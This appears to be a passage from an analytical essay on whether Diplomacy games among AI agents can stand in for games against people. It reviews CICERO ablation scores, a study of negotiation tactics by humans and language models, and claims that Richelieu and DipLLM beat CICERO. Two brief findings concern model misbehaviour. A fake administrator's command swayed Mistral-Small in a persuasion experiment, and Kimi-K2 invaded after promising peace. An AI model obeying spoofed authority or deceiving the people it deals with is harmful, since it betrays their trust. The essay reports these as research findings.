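Messages add 12 percentage points for the agent with strong tactics but only 2 for the one with weak tactics. Strong tactics add 6 points without messages and 16 with them. Of the 18-point improvement from 8% to 26%, we could credit 2 points to messages if we add them before strong tactics, or 12 if we add them after. The numbers are invented, but both sides of the dispute over CICERO could find support in a table like this. Taking messages away from a strong agent shows how much that agent relies on them, but doesn't divide its score into a part due to talk and a part due to planning.

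### People at the table

Programs played every seat in all the experiments with these variants described here, so the results can't show whether a model that makes good contracts or keeps the peace with copies of itself would do the same with a person. Mukobi and colleagues list the lack of skilled human players as a disadvantage of Welfare Diplomacy, because it leaves little good human play to learn from. It also leaves no human standard to compare a model's score with.

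Contracts may be the easiest of these variants to try with people. A player could choose from a list of possible deals on a screen, and a model could choose from the same list. Nobody could then identify a machine by its writing, though its choice of deals might still reveal it. Researchers could therefore tell everyone that some players were machines, with less risk that people would single them out.

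## Whether games among models can stand in for games against people

In simulated games, CICERO's messages made a large difference against agents that imitate people but hardly any against copies of CICERO. Newer projects that use language models as opponents have to show that their results don't depend in the same way on who receives the messages.

### How much talking helped CICERO

In each simulated game, one agent played against six copies of another, either an imitation agent or the full CICERO. Each pairing played 280 games. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives the average scores.

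| Lone agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| CICERO without nonsense filters | 35.8% | Not tested |
| CICERO without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO with a value model trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation agent, sending more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
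| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| CICERO, sending nothing | 13.7% | Not tested |
| CICERO, sending nothing and ignoring messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent, sending nothing | 1.1% | Not tested |

Against imitation agents, CICERO scored 18 percentage points lower when it sent no messages and 18 points higher when it sent four times as many as usual. The quality of the messages made no measurable difference. Without the intents that tied its messages to its plans, or the filters that caught nonsense, CICERO scored the same or slightly higher, which the team attributed to these versions sending more messages. Against six copies of CICERO, sending four times as many messages raised its score by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

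The team attributes this to a misleading correlation that imitation agents learned from human games, where two players who exchange many friendly messages usually also treat each other well on the board. An imitation agent that receives many friendly messages therefore acts like an ally, even if the sender has done nothing to deserve it. This resembles the false thank-you that could persuade an imitation model to send its army to Belgium. A person who gets eight cheerful messages from a neighbour can still notice the neighbour's fleets approaching.

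Whether planning or talk matters more can depend on the opponents. Against imitation agents, a CICERO that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.8%, while an imitation agent that talked but did no planning scored 14.3%. Against CICEROs, the order reversed, with the silent CICERO scoring 10.5% and the talking imitation agent 4.5%. This is why the team doubted that such games can test an agent's dialogue.

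CICERO used its more talkative setting in the league and averaged 25.8% against people, compared with 50.4% against imitation agents and 15.7% against copies of itself. This places people roughly between the two kinds of agent as opponents. But the three groups also differ in how well they move their units, so we can't tell from these scores how much people responded to CICERO's messages.

### Do language models negotiate like people?

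A modern language model can compare an offer with the board, so it might stand in for a person better than an imitation agent does. But it can also have weaknesses that people don't share. In the persuasion experiment by Duffy and colleagues, a fake administrator's command, which would fool few people, softened Mistral-Small's attitude towards an enemy 31% of the time.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models write. The researchers started with 4,000 games between people on webDiplomacy, chosen by the site's administrator. Each game had more than three experienced players, and nobody failed to submit orders. The researchers used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to check every message for eight tactics, then looked at how many supply centres the sender gained that game year.

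| Tactic | What counts | Correlation with centres gained | Regression coefficient, allowing for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | Plans or proposals for a move | 0.24 | +0.54 |
| Rapport | Building trust with the recipient | 0.20 | +0.41 |
| Sharing information | News about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Justifying or predicting moves | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologies | Regret about past moves | 0.18 | 0.00 |
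| Compliment | Praise or a greeting | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Reassurance | Support for a worried recipient | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | The sender's opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages themselves to check the judge, Qwen3-8B. It agreed with them moderately well on average, and better than paid crowd workers had. It was good at spotting apologies and compliments but weaker on personal thoughts.

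All eight tactics correlated with gaining centres, largely because players who wrote more used more of every tactic. When the researchers controlled for how much players wrote, only discussing moves and building rapport still had a clear positive link with success, and four tactics had a negative one. The strongest simple correlation, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in centres gained. Programs that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time. The paper compares this with a 50% baseline, but its precision and recall figures imply that always guessing "no gain" would be right about 54% of the time.

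Eventual winners also used the tactics more than losers who held the same number of centres. With five centres, winners averaged about 20 uses a year and losers 12.5. But a player with more allies has more people to write to, so this difference doesn't show that the messages won the games. Imitation agents trained on games from the same website could learn that frequent writers tend to have allies. In the simulated games, more talk raised CICERO's score, but only because the listening agents acted as if frequent writers always had allies.

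Li and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from the human games and asked three models to write one player's next reply in each. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, and Magistral with 24 billion parameters. Magistral's mix of tactics was closest to the human one, and the R1-trained Llama's was furthest. All three had trouble matching people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts.

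The models also used words about social ties, commitment and authority 1.4 to 2.0 times as often as people did. In a typical reply, a model promised to "continue to work together", while one human player told another, "I expected nothing from you". People hedged more and were more willing to joke or complain.

The researchers then trained the models further on 18,420 human messages from turns in which a player's centre count rose. This brought the models' mix of tactics closer to that of humans but barely changed their word use. They also still made mistakes about the map. In one reply, a model offered to move an army from Belgium to Moscow, which is impossible in one turn.

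The study's measure of tactics may exaggerate the differences. It records whether each tactic appears in a player's side of the conversation that turn, then divides by the number of sentences. A one-sentence message that proposes a move scores 1 for that tactic, while a five-sentence message that proposes five moves scores 0.2. A model that writes longer replies than people would look different even if it made the same kinds of offer. The researchers also checked the judge only on messages written by people.

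The models in this study played no games, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The results still give some reason to think that models that play only against each other rarely have to deal with the blunt, joking or half-committed messages that people send. Larger models may write more like people, but this would have to be tested separately.

### What "beating CICERO" has meant

Two papers report agents that did better than CICERO, but the results come from games among programs.

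| Agent | Game | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richelieu | Full-press | Three or four CICEROs, with copies of Richelieu in the other seats | Each Richelieu won 6.8% and 6.7% of games in two tests, and each CICERO 6.0% and 6.1% |
| DipLLM | No-press | A pool of five agents, none using search | DipLLM averaged 23.0% and CICERO 20.8% |
| DipLLM | No-press | Six CICEROs using search | DipLLM reportedly won more than 14.3% of games |

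*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built around a general language model such as GPT-4. Each turn, the agent decides which players are friends or enemies and sets a short-term goal. It compares that goal with similar situations stored in its memory, negotiates, and then writes its orders. It fills the memory by playing against itself, without any human games.

In games against four CICEROs, players running plain GPT-4 each won 0.4% of the time. The full design raised this to 5.2%, and adding self-play raised it to 6.7%. Matching CICERO in games with messages, without training on human Diplomacy games, is an achievement.

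Wins alone are less clear evidence that Richelieu was better. Guan and colleagues say they typically played 1,000 games per test. With that many games, two equally strong agents would produce a combined gap in wins at least this large about one time in nine. The evidence is stronger if we also count games in which a player led a draw. Each Richelieu then finished first 15.3% of the time and each CICERO 13.0%, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

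But every table had three or four Richelieus, which may have cooperated easily with one another, as copies of SearchBot did in no-press games. Testing one Richelieu among six CICEROs, and one CICERO among six Richelieus, would show how much this matters.

In the paper's test of social reasoning, Richelieu identified other players' relationships correctly about 86% of the time and their intentions about 75% of the time. All seven players ran Richelieu, four on GPT-4 and three on Llama 3, so the agent was guessing the goals of players that chose goals the same way it did. That is probably easier than guessing what a person wants.

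DipLLM is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that plays without messages. It chooses orders for one unit at a time, given the orders it has already chosen. A player with ten units and 26 options for each has about 140 trillion possible combinations, but this method needs only ten choices among 26. To create training examples, the researchers had DipNet play games and used piKL to estimate the value of its orders. Since DipNet imitates people, DipLLM learned some human habits indirectly.

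Training the model and having it choose one order at a time each raised its score against six DipNets. It scored 0.2% with neither, 0.8% with training alone, 9.9% with one-at-a-time choice alone, and 29.4% with both.

The researchers beat CICERO in the pool of five, but only in games without its messages and with search, the main part of its planning, switched off. They switched off search for every agent to save time.

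*DipLLM* also tests its agent against six copies of CICERO that use search. It reports a win rate above 14.3% and treats 14.3% as the threshold for equal strength. Equal players would each win that often only if every game ended in a solo win, so the true threshold is lower. However, an appendix table gives DipLLM a win rate of only 13.1%, with an average score of 16.7%, just above an equal share. The opponent is CICERO in the table's caption but DipNet in the text. CICERO seems more likely, because DipLLM scored much higher against six DipNets elsewhere in the paper.

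The claim that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of CICERO's training data is also approximate. The DipLLM researchers estimated the amount of data CICERO used from its computing hardware, because the CICERO paper doesn't give an exact figure.

Neither result shows whether these agents would average more than CICERO's 25.8% against people. DipLLM can't negotiate. Richelieu can, but it learned the game by playing against itself, and earlier agents trained this way had trouble with human allies. Its language model was trained on a great deal of human writing, which may help it avoid the same problem.

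### What games among models can support

Some claims need no human opponents. All-model games can support the following:

- **A model follows the rules.** The game engine checks every order, so nobody has to judge whether it was legal. The error rate may still depend on the opponents, because a model that gains more units has more orders to write.
- **One model outscores another in a stated field.** The games measure this directly, if there are enough of them. The field has to include the seating as well as the opponents. Paquette and colleagues found no significant difference in 2019 between the ratings of two versions of DipNet in mixed games, but one did better when each played alone against six copies of the other.
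- **A prompt changes how a model plays.** Researchers can keep the position and the opponents fixed and change only the wording, so a consistent difference must come from the prompt.
- **A model will deceive others in this setting.** A single game is enough if the model's private plan contradicts what it tells another player. Kimi-K2's invasion of Italy after promising peace in return for a withdrawal comes close to this. It doesn't tell us how often the model would deceive people.

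Other claims need different evidence:

- **A model can persuade people.** Only models hear its arguments in these games. The simulated CICERO games show that a listener can reward messages for reasons that have little to do with what they say.
- **A model would outrank another against people.** Earlier agents changed places when their opponents changed, and people are a different set of opponents.
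- **Skill at Diplomacy carries over to other tasks.** The games measure only Diplomacy, and training for it can matter more than general ability. DipLLM averaged 60.7% in a no-press pool with o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, none of which scored above 16.3%. Nobody would conclude that this small model is the better negotiator at work.

Guan and colleagues expect their design to suit most social tasks and plan to use it for negotiation in business and finance, but their experiments cover only Diplomacy. A search of arXiv found no evidence that training on Diplomacy improves performance on other tasks.

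### Could the ranking still carry over?

People who build all-model tournaments could accept these limits and still defend their rankings, because models might score differently against people than against each other but finish in the same order.

There is some evidence that games among models can stand in for games against people. Four no-press agents finished in nearly the same order against people in 2022 as they had among programs. In the simulated CICERO games, six of the seven agents tested against both imitation agents and CICEROs also kept the same order, although some of the gaps were small. The exception, the silent CICERO, ranked last against imitation agents and fourth against CICEROs. Rankings may therefore carry over better when agents differ in planning than when they differ in how they talk, and a test of negotiation needs to measure the latter.

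Duffy and colleagues note that their ranking agrees fairly well with Chatbot Arena ratings. Most of the agreement comes from the four models at or near the top of both lists. Among the other eight, the correlation is slightly negative, at about −0.2. Chatbot Arena voters also judge whether an answer is helpful, not whether they would trust a rival enough to leave a border undefended.

To test whether rankings from games among models carry over to games against people, researchers would need to rate the same models in both. They could choose twelve models of widely varying strength and publish the ranking from games among models first. Each model would then play 40 games against six people, with no other machine in the game. Both sets of games should use the same software, message limits, end date and scoring rule, with powers assigned at random. Players should know beforehand that a machine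 may be present.

Three of the twelve models should also enter a second time, with instructions to write to every player each turn. If these versions placed higher in the all-model ranking but not in games against people, the ranking would be rewarding messages that people ignore. Researchers should also check whether Chatbot Arena ratings predict the human results as well as the all-model ranking does. If they do, the tournaments add little to predictions of how models will do against people.

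The twelve main entrants would need 480 games, or 5,760 hours of people's time at two hours a game. Paying each player $70 a game would cost about $200,000. The three extra entrants would add a quarter to both the hours and the cost.

Luck would still make the results less precise. Given the spread of 28 points per game estimated earlier, each model's average against people would have a standard error of 4.4 points. If the models' true averages had a standard deviation of six points, even a perfect match between the rankings would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.8. With twelve models, the study would have roughly a 90% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero, but it could not distinguish a perfect match from a fairly good one.

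A cheaper version could start with four models that all-model games separate clearly, plus a more talkative copy of one of them. Five players would be too few for a useful correlation, but a clear reversal in games against people would show that the all-model ranking can't be assumed to hold there. Duffy and colleagues list human opponents as future work, and a search of arXiv found no study that rated the same language models in both kinds of game.
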